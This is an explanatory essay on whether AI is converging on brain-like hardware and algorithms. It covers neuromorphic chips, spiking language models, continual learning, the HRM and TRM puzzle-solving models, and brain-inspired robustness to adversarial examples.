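In 2024, IBM ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards. It reported that the system was 47 times faster than the most energy-efficient GPU it tested, and 73 times more energy-efficient than the fastest. These were different GPUs, so NorthPole didn't necessarily beat either one by both margins.

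Each SpiNNaker 2 chip, which came out of the Human Brain Project, has 152 small general-purpose processors, along with circuits for the multiplications that ordinary neural networks need. In 2024 researchers used it to run a small language model whose units send signals only when their activity is high enough. The model matched an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that led the field before the transformer. The researchers reported that the chip used less energy than conventional hardware when it processed one input at a time.

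Event cameras apply the same principle to sensing. An ordinary camera records every pixel many times a second, whereas each pixel in an event camera sends a signal only when its brightness changes, so an event camera pointed at an empty corridor sends almost nothing. In 2017, IBM connected an event camera to TrueNorth, its earlier spiking chip, and trained the system to recognise 11 hand gestures. It was right 96.5% of the time, took about a tenth of a second to respond, and used less than 0.2 watts. This is probably the best kind of task for neuromorphic hardware, because the input already consists of sparse events and the system doesn't have to serve many users at once. However, the low power use doesn't by itself show that a small conventional chip would have needed more power to do the same job.

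### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, ran a language model with 370 million weights on 24 Loihi 2 chips. Each weight in the model's main layers is −1, 0 or 1 (times a shared scale), so the chip can add or subtract instead of multiplying. Unlike a transformer, which uses attention, the model keeps a summary of the text so far and updates it with each token. The summary stays the same size however long the text is, which suits a chip with little memory.

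They compared it with models running on a Jetson Orin Nano, Nvidia's small computer for robots and other devices, and on an H100. These are the results for generating text after an input of about 500 tokens, with one user:

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|
| 370-million-weight model on Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 0.4 |
| Same model on an H100 | 13.4 | 10.1 |
| Transformer of the same size on an H100 | 22.4 | 5.5 |
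| Qwen transformer, 500 million weights, on a Jetson | 13.4 | 0.8 |

Loihi 2 wins easily, but the comparison favors it in several ways. The ordinary models used 16-bit numbers, although engineers often run models on small devices with 4 or 8 bits. The Qwen model was also larger and much more capable, averaging 51% on six language tests, compared with 40% for the model that Abreu and colleagues adapted and about 33% for random guessing. The Loihi 2 version also left out the layers that turn text into numbers and back again, which would need about 7 more chips.

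The H100 did badly here because it was serving one user. It drew about 135 watts (10.1 joules per token × 13.4 tokens per second). Even at its maximum of 700 watts, it would match Loihi 2's energy per token with about 130 users in a batch, as long as each still received 13.4 tokens per second. A GPU can also process many tokens of a prompt at once, and the H100 used less energy per token than Loihi 2 when reading prompts of 4,000 tokens or more.

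The experiment also shows that energy estimates can be far too low. From tests on a single chip, Abreu and colleagues had estimated that the whole model would use 0.059 joules per token when generating text. When they ran it on 24 chips, it used 0.405 joules, nearly seven times as much. They expect further work to close most of the gap.

### SpikingBrain

Most larger spiking language models began as ordinary transformers. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 7 billion and 76 billion weights, that a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences made from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. The team replaced most of the attention layers with ones that need less computation, then trained the models on about 150 billion more tokens, roughly 2% of what training from scratch would have taken.

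They found the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron too complex and unstable for models of this size, so they removed the leak and squeezed all the time steps into one calculation:

spike count = round(x ÷ θ)

where x is the number an ordinary network would have sent, and the threshold θ adjusts to the average size of these numbers. For example, if x is 2.1 and θ is 0.4, then x ÷ θ is 5.25 and the count is 5. A spiking chip could send this as five spikes, or more cheaply as the binary number 101, which needs only two spikes in three time steps.

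This is very close to how engineers store an ordinary network's numbers in fewer bits, since they also divide by a scale and round the result. Little remains of the spiking neuron except a way of sending the rounded number.

The smaller model scored 65.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 74.2% for the Qwen model it came from. The larger one scored 73.6%, close to the 7-billion-weight model it came from, but it has about ten times as many weights, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. These scores are from before the team converted the models' signals to spikes, which lowered average performance by about 2%.

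The project's most impressive result is speed on long inputs. With an input of 1 million tokens, the smaller model started answering 26.5 times sooner than Qwen. Pan and colleagues estimate an advantage of more than 100 times at 4 million tokens, but they extrapolated Qwen's time rather than measuring it. The speed comes from attention layers that need less computation. The models ran on GPUs, where spikes don't help.

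Pan and colleagues estimated the energy saving from spikes for hardware they didn't have. Their model sends 1.13 spikes per number on average, and each spike adds an 8-bit weight, which takes about 0.03 picojoules, so an operation takes about 0.034 picojoules. An ordinary 8-bit multiplication and addition takes 0.23 picojoules, which gives a saving of 85%. They acknowledge that this assumes ideal hardware.

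It also covers only the arithmetic. Fetching each 8-bit weight from memory like the H100's, at 11.68 picojoules per bit, would take another 93 picojoules. About 18% of the model's channels send no spikes, so the chip could skip their weights. Including the arithmetic, the energy for an average operation would fall from about 94 picojoules to 76, a saving of 19%, nearly all of it from the skipped weights.

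*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) made a stronger comparison. The team designed a circuit for spiking arithmetic and simulated it in detail, using real data from their new 5-billion-weight model. The circuit used 317 milliwatts, compared with 593 for a similar circuit that did ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, and it would also be much smaller. The baseline is fair in its precision. But the circuit is only one part of a chip, it receives its weights from outside, and nobody has built it. For today's GPUs, the team supplies a second version of the model that uses ordinary 8-bit numbers and no spikes.

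### How far behind are they?

Brain-inspired language models are much smaller and much less capable than the most advanced AI systems. SpikingBrain2.0 scores within a few points of Qwen3-4B, the model it was made from, on many standard tests, but the gap is wider on difficult reasoning. Its best version scored 43% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored 73%. Leading models had already passed 90% in 2025.

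Size is an even bigger problem for models that run on actual neuromorphic chips. The Loihi 2 model fits about 15 million weights on each chip. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about 1 trillion. At the same density, Kimi K2 would need about 65,000 chips, or 56 machines the size of Hala Point. Newer chips could hold more, but a system this large would also have to send many messages between chips.

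### Who uses neuromorphic hardware?

Customers for brain-like chips are mostly research laboratories and makers of small devices. SpiNNcloud, the Dresden company behind the commercial version of SpiNNaker 2, has sold machines to universities and to Sandia. Sony and the French company Prophesee make event sensors for tasks such as inspecting fast-moving factory lines. BrainChip in Australia and Innatera in the Netherlands sell designs or chips for devices that must listen or watch continuously on very little power, such as a sensor that wakes a larger processor when it detects a voice.

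These are small businesses by the standards of the AI industry. BrainChip, one of the few with public accounts, had less than $1 million in revenue in 2024, while Nvidia's data-centre business had more than $100 billion in its financial year ending in January 2025. Investors have shown more interest in brain-like chips than customers have. Unconventional AI, which aims to build computers as energy-efficient as the brain, raised $475 million in 2025 before it had a product.

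No frontier developer is publicly known to train or serve its main models on neuromorphic (brain-inspired) hardware. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it signed a non-binding letter of intent to spend $51 million on chips from Rain, a start-up developing such hardware. Rain struggled to raise money and never supplied OpenAI with a chip for its main models. In 2025, OpenAI announced that it would develop its own AI chips with Broadcom, a large maker of conventional chips.

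### The hardware lottery

Spiking networks may have fallen behind partly because they lacked suitable hardware. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, even if it isn't better. She also argues that a good idea can look like a failure without the right hardware. For example, researchers knew how to train neural networks with backpropagation in the 1980s, but these networks took over the field only after 2012, when GPUs made it practical to train large ones.

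The winner then shapes the next generation of hardware. GPUs were good at multiplying large tables of numbers, so researchers favoured networks that consisted mostly of such multiplications. Nvidia responded by adding circuits designed mainly for this operation. The transformer suited those chips better than recurrent networks did, and its success gave chip designers another reason to specialise. Hooker warns that specialised hardware makes it increasingly expensive to explore other ideas.

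Spiking networks are poorly suited to GPUs. A GPU works through large blocks of numbers in step with a clock, so it gains little when a few scattered neurons stay silent. Software adds to the problem. Abreu and colleagues couldn't run their own model on the Jetson for comparison because the device didn't support Triton, a programming tool the model relied on. The SpikingBrain team avoided much of this difficulty by starting from a trained transformer, but kept most of its design as a result.

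The hardware lottery weakens one argument against convergence, because the poor results of spiking networks don't prove that they are worse in principle. But it also makes convergence less likely, because ordinary networks have a head start of many years and hundreds of billions of dollars, which raises the cost of switching. The calculations by Yan and colleagues don't suggest that spiking networks have a big enough advantage to justify that cost. A lack of suitable hardware can't explain this result, because the calculations compare both kinds of network on specialised chips.

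### Are ordinary chips becoming more brain-like?

Features associated with the brain can spread without neuromorphic chips. Memory is moving closer to computation, both in the memory-filled chips from Cerebras and Groq and in GPUs, whose makers now stack memory right beside the processor. Chips and models also skip more calculations. Since 2020, Nvidia's GPUs have been able to skip half the multiplications in a layer if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Many large language models consist of separate "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. Pan and colleagues compare this to the brain's specialised regions. The larger SpikingBrain model uses about 15% of its weights at a time.

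This is convergence in the sense used here, in a few hardware features. GPU designers put memory closer to the processor because moving data takes time and energy, as it does in brains, and not to imitate neurons. But the resemblance is loose. A GPU skips zeros in a fixed pattern so that its circuits can stay synchronized, whereas neurons become inactive at irregular times. None of these changes gives GPUs spikes or learning rules that use only local signals.

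Neuromorphic chips, meanwhile, have become more like ordinary ones. Early versions sent only simple spikes, but Loihi 2 can attach a number of up to 32 bits to each spike, and the language model that ran on it used 16-bit signals. SpiNNaker 2 added circuits for ordinary multiplication, and IBM followed TrueNorth, which used spikes, with NorthPole, which doesn't. So the two kinds of chip are converging partly because neuromorphic engineers are giving up some of the brain-like features of their designs. NorthPole may be the best guide to where this leads. Like a brain, it stores its weights close to where it computes with them, but it runs the same kinds of neural network as a GPU.

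## Does learning from experience require brain-like algorithms?

AI could adopt brain-like learning algorithms and still run on ordinary chips. People outdo machines most clearly at learning. They can pick up a skill from a few examples, keep improving for decades, and handle objects they have never seen, whereas most AI models' weights stay fixed after release. Developers would have a strong commercial reason to adopt a brain-like algorithm if nothing else could close this gap. But ordinary methods have already closed part of it, and in the case researchers have examined most closely, the brain-like structure contributed little.

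### How much experience do people need?

People learn to drive with far less practice than AI models do. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that its writer passed a driving test in Florida after 50 hours of supervised practice. The AI model that drives Waymo's taxis has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's model has driven more than 130,000 times as far on real roads alone.

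The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because its cars drive most of those miles to carry passengers, and nobody has shown that the model needed them all. The teenager had also spent about 16 years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, told Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters "in the human world", not at learning in general. If so, part of their advantage comes from evolution, and a better learning algorithm wouldn't supply it.

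People also keep learning on the job. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador and colleagues contrast a physician, who improves with every patient, with an AI program that reads medical scans. The program performs worse at a hospital with different scanners, and it can't correct itself. Its developers could let it keep updating its weights, but then it might lose what it had already learned.

### Why new lessons erase old ones

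A neural network that trains only on new material tends to lose its older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. It can happen in a network with a single unit. Suppose the unit has two inputs, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has two lessons to learn:

- Lesson A: both inputs are 1, and the right output is 2.
- Lesson B: only the first input is 1, and the right output is 3.

The weights start at 0. At each step, the training program corrects the error by changing the weights on the active inputs by equal amounts.

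| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Output for A (should be 2) | Output for B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After lesson A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After lesson B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After repeating A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| After repeating B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| After many more repeats of both | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Training the unit on lesson B makes its answer to lesson A wrong, even though weights of 3 and −1 would get both right. Training on B alone can't find those weights because it ignores errors on A. Alternating between the lessons does find them.

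Large networks have the same problem because each skill depends on many weights that also contribute to other skills. Developers can avoid it by mixing old training data with the new, but they then have to store the old data and use more compute to train on it again.

### How brains may keep old memories

Complementary learning systems theory holds that the brain solves this problem with two kinds of memory. The hippocampus can record an event after one or a few exposures. It uses only a few of its neurons for each event, so memories of similar events don't overwrite one another. The cortex learns slowly and picks out what many events have in common. During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent events to the cortex, which gradually absorbs them alongside what it has already learned. Replay serves much the same purpose as the repeated lessons in the table.

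James McClelland and colleagues set out the best-known version of the theory in 1995, but AI researchers had already found a use for replay. In 1992 Long-Ji Lin described a reinforcement-learning system that stored its past experiences and trained on them again, mainly to learn more from each one. The method works with ordinary networks and backpropagation, so developers can use replay without copying anything else about the hippocampus.

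A second proposal draws on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that affect many connections at once. They can tell a brain region when to learn and how much. In simplified form,

change in a connection = learning rate × local signal × gate

where the local signal depends on the activity of the two neurons that the connection joins, and the neuromodulators set the gate. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the local signal is 2, the connection changes by 0.2 when the gate is 1 and stays as it is when the gate is 0. A brain can therefore use a connection all day and change it only when something important happens.

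Etter describes a circuit in which one type of inhibitory neuron may normally block the signals that would let a cell's connections change. When something important happens, a second type may silence the first, allowing learning to go ahead. He notes that AI models rarely combine a broadcast signal with local ones in this way.

Other researchers have tried to replace backpropagation. One alternative, feedback alignment, sends the error backwards through fixed random weights instead of exact copies of the forward ones. Etter reports that this works surprisingly well, because the forward weights adjust until the random feedback becomes useful. A related method, which copies only the sign of each forward weight, has come close to backpropagation on ImageNet in some cases. These results make it easier to believe that brains could learn in a similar way, but they give developers little reason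 to switch, because backpropagation still works best.

### The NeuroAI roadmap

Zador and colleagues published the most detailed plan for brain-inspired AI in April 2026, after a workshop of about 70 people that the US National Science Foundation had convened the previous August. They identify three gaps in current AI. It can't act competently in the physical world, it doesn't learn continuously and so copes badly with anything unfamiliar, and it uses too much energy and data. They think that scaling alone is unlikely to close any of these gaps. These are some of their goals:

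| Gap | Within 5 years | In 5–10 years | In 10–20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical world | Robots that adapt to new loads and terrain, and pull back from damage as if in pain | Fleets of robots that share what they learn | Robots that work independently around people |
| Learning | Several memory systems that work at different speeds | AI that keeps track of its own uncertainty | Agents that gain knowledge for years without losing any |
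| Efficiency | Chips for recurrent networks | Stacked chips that combine sensors, memory and computation | A machine that matches today's large computing clusters on less than 1 kilowatt |

For robots, they recommend layers of control that work at different speeds, like those behind the reflex that keeps your gaze steady when you turn your head. The reflex takes about 10 milliseconds, too fast for the cortex to take part. When you put on new glasses, the reflex moves your eyes by the wrong amount. The cerebellum, a region that fine-tunes movement, detects the error and corrects the reflex over hours or days. The correction then moves to the brainstem, which can apply it immediately. A robot built on this principle would have fast, simple circuits to keep it safe and slower ones to learn and plan.

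Some parts of the plan don't come from the brain. A fleet of robots could pool its memories, and if the robots succeeded because they shared data, they would be doing something no brain can do. The plan also relies on control theory, a branch of engineering mathematics, to guarantee that the lower layers behave safely.

### Have the gaps closed?

Language models can learn from experience after deployment, so Zador and colleagues go too far when they claim that AI systems can't. A model can learn from anything in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Context windows now hold up to millions of tokens. At 150 words a minute and two tokens a word, a million tokens is about 56 hours of speech, as much as someone could tell a new colleague by talking nonstop for seven eight-hour days.

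A model can also save notes to a file and read them when it starts the next task. Zador and colleagues describe such methods as workarounds, because the system's weights, and so its lasting picture of the world, stay the same. That is true, but it matters only if the system performs worse as a result. Notes are enough for remembering a customer's preferences or a company's coding rules, but they help much less with skills that people can't put into words, such as telling from a machine's sound that it is about to fail.

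AI developers can also do for all their models together what the brain does overnight. They collect records of how the current model performed and train the next version on a mix of those records and older data. The records serve as the hippocampus and the training run as the cortex. Similarly, a single Waymo car may learn nothing lasting from a strange junction, but a later version of the software can learn from it and be installed in every car. The main drawback is that a new version can take months, whereas a person improves by the next morning.

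Robots are still far behind people at physical tasks. Zador and colleagues wrote that no existing system could make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. But in 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots putting away dishes and wiping up spills in homes that weren't in their training data, although they didn't always succeed. The robots ran on a transformer that was first trained on images and text. Robots are therefore improving through much the same methods as language models, though with far less data.

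### Who is betting on a new design?

Several well-known researchers have left large AI companies because they think these methods will not be enough. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, launched AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion, according to the publication Transformer. He wants AI to have a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and how the AI's own actions would change things. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed summary of the future. If a glass falls off a table, a system that predicts every pixel has to work out where each splinter lands, whereas JEPA only has to predict that the glass will break. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it hadn't seen before.

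David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence in April 2026. He wants systems to learn everything from their own trial and error, without imitating people. His best precedent is AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in 2017 by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. But unlike running a restaurant, chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games quickly.

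A world model may not require a new design. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and its internal activity came to represent the board, which was not in its training data. In a later experiment, transformers learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but the street map implied by their answers contained impossible routes. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

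Success by these companies won't necessarily support the convergence claim. JEPA is only loosely brain-inspired, and V-JEPA 2 consists of transformers trained with backpropagation. Silver's approach resembles the brain's reward system mainly because it uses temporal-difference learning, which engineers didn't take from the brain.

Steven Byrnes expects a more brain-like design to replace language models. In his view, the human cortex more or less runs one learning algorithm across its whole surface, starting from random connections, and this algorithm accounts for most of human intelligence. It also has to be simple enough for the genome to specify. The genome has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people with the same basic brain went on to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes suspects that a machine with an algorithm this good could be trained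 to human level, and run, on something like a single gaming GPU.

He illustrates the difference with a restaurant. To get a language model to run one, he expects developers would collect emails and files from successful owners or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. Human owners have never needed either, and he thinks a brain-like AI would also learn on the job.

An algorithm could fit easily into the genome and still take researchers a very long time to find, which weakens the argument from the genome. The human genome contains about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it could hold about 750 megabytes of instructions. That is much smaller than a large model's weights but far larger than the program that trains the model, and the training program is the fairer comparison. Some of Byrnes's critics also think that the cortex and the transformer already do roughly the same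 job, building a model of the world by prediction, and that language models mainly lack the functions of other parts of the brain. If these critics are right, engineers could add the missing functions to a language model instead of replacing it.

Scott Alexander considers how soon a new design might arrive. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), he replies to people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that if something has lasted for a years, the chance that it will last at least another t years is

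a ÷ (a + t)

The transformer was nine years old when he wrote. The chance that it will go another nine years without an equally important successor is 9 ÷ 18, or 50%. The chance that it will go another three years without one is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, so the chance of a successor within three years is 25%. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years.

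This is a reasonable reply to anyone who is sure that a new paradigm is decades away, but it is a weak forecast. Each estimate comes from a single interval, and the result depends on which events count as landmarks. Alexander's list also includes models that reason step by step, which date from 2024. Counting from then would give a 25% chance of a comparable advance within about eight months.

His second argument matters more for convergence. He thinks developers won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling stalls, he expects them to try existing proposals and scale up whichever one gets results. A brain-inspired algorithm could then be adopted, but only if it outperformed the other proposals.

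### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

One brain-inspired design has already had a thorough test of this kind. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced a network based on three features of the brain: higher and lower levels of processing, different speeds at each level, and loops that let the brain revise its first impressions. The network, called HRM, has only 27 million weights. It solves puzzles by revising a list of numbers, its internal state, without writing out its reasoning in words.

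HRM has a fast module, meant for detailed work, and a slow one, meant for planning. Each is a small transformer. The model works like this:

1. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle, its own last state and the slow module's state.
2. The slow module updates its state once, using the fast module's result.
3. The two modules repeat this cycle, and the model gives an answer.
4. The model starts again from the states it has reached and tries to improve the answer, for up to 16 rounds. During training, it gets feedback after every round.

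During training, the program traces errors back through only the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues consider this more biologically plausible than tracing errors through every step, and it saves memory.

They tested HRM on very hard Sudoku puzzles, large mazes, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from two or three pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. HRM learned each type of puzzle from about 1,000 examples, plus altered copies of those examples for Sudoku and ARC-AGI. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which was far more expensive to train.

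Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse cortex, using the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions a network's activity varies in:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. The ratio is 3² ÷ 3 = 3 if activity varies equally in three directions, and 1 if it varies in only one. In mice, the ratio is about 2.25 times as large in higher areas of the cortex as in lower ones. In the trained HRM, it was 89.95 for the slow module and 30.22 for the fast module, a factor of about 3. Before training, the two were almost equal. This evidence is correlational, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't show that HRM solves puzzles well because it shares this pattern with the mouse cortex.

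### What happened when researchers removed the hierarchy?

The non-profit ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, tested HRM on puzzles that nobody outside the organization had seen. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes the first score as impressive for such a small model. ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time to find out what produced the result.

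Replacing the fast and slow modules alone with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by no more than about 5 percentage points. Even that may overstate the value of the hierarchy, because HRM used more computation than the transformer. The repeated rounds mattered far more, since the score roughly doubled when the maximum number of rounds in training rose from one to eight. Most of this benefit came from training with multiple rounds, because a model trained that way did much better even when it had only one round to answer. When ARC Prize removed 560 of the 960 training tasks and kept only those from the test set (without their answers), the score fell from 41% to 31%. So HRM had learned most of what it needed from the examples that came with the test puzzles.

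Two months later, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced HRM with something simpler. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one two-layer network that does both jobs. She rejects the biological account of the two states. In her view, one is simply the current answer, and the other holds the working that led to it. A model needs both for the same reason that a person solving a Sudoku puzzle needs the half-filled grid and some notes in the margin. These are the scores she reports:

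| Model | Weights | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, one pass | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 million for Sudoku, 19 million for the rest | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

Jolicoeur-Martineau then put some of HRM's features back into the best Sudoku version and tried other numbers of states:

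| Version of TRM | Sudoku accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete model | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| Errors traced through only the last two updates, as in HRM | 56.5% |

The feature that Wang and colleagues had defended as more biologically plausible lowered the score the most, by 31 percentage points. TRM won first prize for papers in that year's competition, according to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

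Two studies from September 2026 also find that the hierarchy matters little. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) compared shared and separate modules at the same total size. Sharing worked better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate modules were slightly better on Sudoku. Training details mattered much more. Tracing errors back through the same number of steps, but different ones, raised accuracy on unfamiliar arithmetic problems from 18% to 71%. Their own model, with 13.6 million weights and no separate modules, solved 98.4% of the Sudoku puzzles and 59.5% of ARC-AGI-1.

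Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a transformer with a single state slightly outperformed HRM on Sudoku, as long as it could update that state repeatedly. By interfering with HRM's two states as it worked, they also found that the slow module's state held the developing solution in Sudoku, but the fast module's state held the route for most of the process in mazes. The modules therefore don't have fixed roles as planner and worker.

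Looping is the brain-inspired feature that proved useful. Models that revise their answers did far better on Sudoku and mazes than models that make one pass. Brains have many loops and the transformer had dropped them, so their return is weak evidence for convergence. But repeating a step until the answer is good enough is also one of the oldest techniques in computing, and people could think of it without neuroscience.

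These models also provide little evidence about learning during use. When HRM answers a puzzle, it gets only the test grid and an identification number, not the puzzle's examples. It must already have learned from those examples which rule goes with that number, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without more training. TRM has the same limitation. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM's accuracy fell from 40% to zero when it was given blank or random identification numbers.

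Large language models have since scored far higher on the same tests. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a system combining GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5 reached 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2. It cost $11.40 per puzzle on the first test and $38.90 on the second, compared with less than $2 for HRM, including HRM's training. This system also used a loop, but its developer built it around the models instead of inside a network. The models proposed solutions as short programs, and the system then checked and compared the results.

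### Layers that learn at different speeds

In *Nested Learning* (2025), Google researchers propose a model called Hope that deals more directly with forgetting. Its "continuum memory system" consists of blocks of weights that change at different rates. For example, one block might change after every 1,000 tokens and another after every million. The fast block can pick up recent information while the slow one preserves older knowledge, much as the hippocampus and cortex are thought to do. HRM also has two speeds, but they apply to its activity while it solves a puzzle, when its weights don't change.

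The researchers compared this memory with ordinary layers on continual-learning tasks and found that the number of memory levels affected how well a model used information from long texts. This is promising, but it falls far short of showing that a model can learn on the job for years. HRM's early results also looked promising until other researchers tested its parts separately. A similar test of Hope would compare it, using equal computation, with a version whose blocks all change at the same rate and with a rival that simply replays old data.

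Developers can also imitate such a memory without changing any weights. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) describes language-model agents with a medium-term and a long-term memory that both stored earlier questions and answers. On 310 prompts, the system found a usable stored answer 47.7% of the time. Reusing answers saves computation, but the agents became no better at answering new kinds of question.

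### Is it the function or the algorithm that matters?

Demand is strong for AI that keeps learning, so AI will probably become more like people in this respect. That would be convergence in function, but AI would converge on the brain's learning algorithm only if that algorithm did something that notes, replay and regular retraining couldn't do as efficiently.

The best candidates for brain-like learning are skills that an AI has to learn quickly and in one place, and can't write down. A robot in a workshop may need to adapt to a worn tool within minutes, too soon to wait for the next software update. Rules that change connections locally, with a gate to protect older skills, might suit it well. An office assistant needs such rules much less if it can look up last month's emails.

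Learning as a brain does would also have drawbacks. If every copy of a model changed its own weights, the company running them would lose much of the energy saved by batching and would have to test many different models for safety instead of one. Each person has to learn a trade from the beginning because skills can't be copied from one brain to another, but an AI company can train one model and copy it to every customer, so it has less to gain from making each copy learn for itself.

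## Would brain-like AI be safer, and do developers act as if it were?

Testing a different model for every customer would be a heavy burden, but companies might accept it if brain-like AI were safer in other ways. Some neuroscientists think it would be safer, but several people who expect brain-like AI to be very capable think it would be more dangerous than today's language models.

### Which safety features could AI copy?

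*NeuroAI for AI Safety* sorts safety problems into three kinds. Robustness means coping with unexpected inputs, including adversarial examples. Specification means getting a system to do what people mean, even when their instructions are ambiguous. Assurance means checking that it works as intended. Brains seem to be useful models for the first two. People still recognize a chihuahua in a photograph that an attacker has altered to make a network label it a microwave, and they usually work out what a vague request means from its context. Neuroscience may help with the third, because its researchers have spent decades developing methods for studying networks that nobody designed to be understood.

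Brains also have social drives. The roadmap considers a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. An AI with rewards derived from human ones would probably stop well before that, because it would dislike causing suffering and be wary of changing the world drastically.

The roadmap acknowledges that human intelligence isn't safe in itself, so it proposes that engineers copy only the useful mechanisms, not a whole brain. That is sensible, but researchers must first find those mechanisms. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an article in The Transmitter by one of the roadmap's co-authors, says researchers don't yet know why people resist adversarial examples, how they balance competing rewards, or how they simulate other people's minds.

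In 2017 David Jilk and colleagues made the bolder suggestion that the drives behind social interaction may be both essential for developing human-like thought and a good basis for friendliness. If so, anyone who built a working brain-like AI would already have had to give it social drives. *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself* goes further and proposes raising such an AI much like a child, in a caring environment.

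But some people with very little compassion are highly intelligent, so compassion can't be essential to intelligence. One of Jilk's co-authors has since decided that the approach isn't enough. He thinks social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer and, like Baldi and Segerie, that people behave well partly because of the society around them, which would have much less influence over an AGI.

### Do vision models become harder to fool when they learn from brains?

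Researchers have tested robustness more than any other part of the case. One method rewards a vision model for finding the same pictures similar that an animal's brain does. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) gives the formula:

total error = error on the task + α × similarity error

where α sets how much the resemblance to the brain matters. For each pair of pictures,

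similarity error = (arctanh S_model − arctanh S_brain)²

S measures how similar the two pictures' patterns of activity are, where 1 means the patterns have the same shape and 0 means they are unrelated. The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1, so small differences between very similar pictures count for more.

Suppose two photographs of dogs have a similarity of 0.8 in a mouse's brain but 0.2 in the model. The error is (arctanh 0.8 − arctanh 0.2)², or about 0.8. If training raises the model's similarity to 0.6, the error falls to about 0.16.

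Another method puts a simulated primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see, in front of an ordinary network. It consists of fixed filters that respond to edges at various angles, followed by random noise like that in real neurons. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* collects results from both methods and from a third, in which the model learns to predict neurons' responses while it learns to recognise objects:

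| Source of the brain data | Test pictures | Gain in accuracy over an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex | Small photographs with random noise | 12.9–22.5% |
| 188 neurons in monkey inferotemporal cortex | Pictures altered by an attacker | 9.6–20.9% |
| Simulated visual cortex, using data from 102 monkey neurons | Photographs heavily altered by an attacker | 18.1–37.1% |
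| 458 neurons in monkey primary visual cortex | Corrupted photographs | 9.0% |

These gains are large, but they are measured against models that had not been trained to resist attacks. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers create adversarial examples and train the model to answer them correctly. The roadmap compares the two approaches in a simulation that uses an already robust network as a stand-in for the brain. With the smallest training set, an ordinary student network got 45% of attacked examples right. A student that also imitated the robust network's internal activity got 62%, and one with adversarial training got 68%. Combining the two methods added at most about 1 percentage point to adversarial training alone, and developers could probably have gained as much by doubling the computation.

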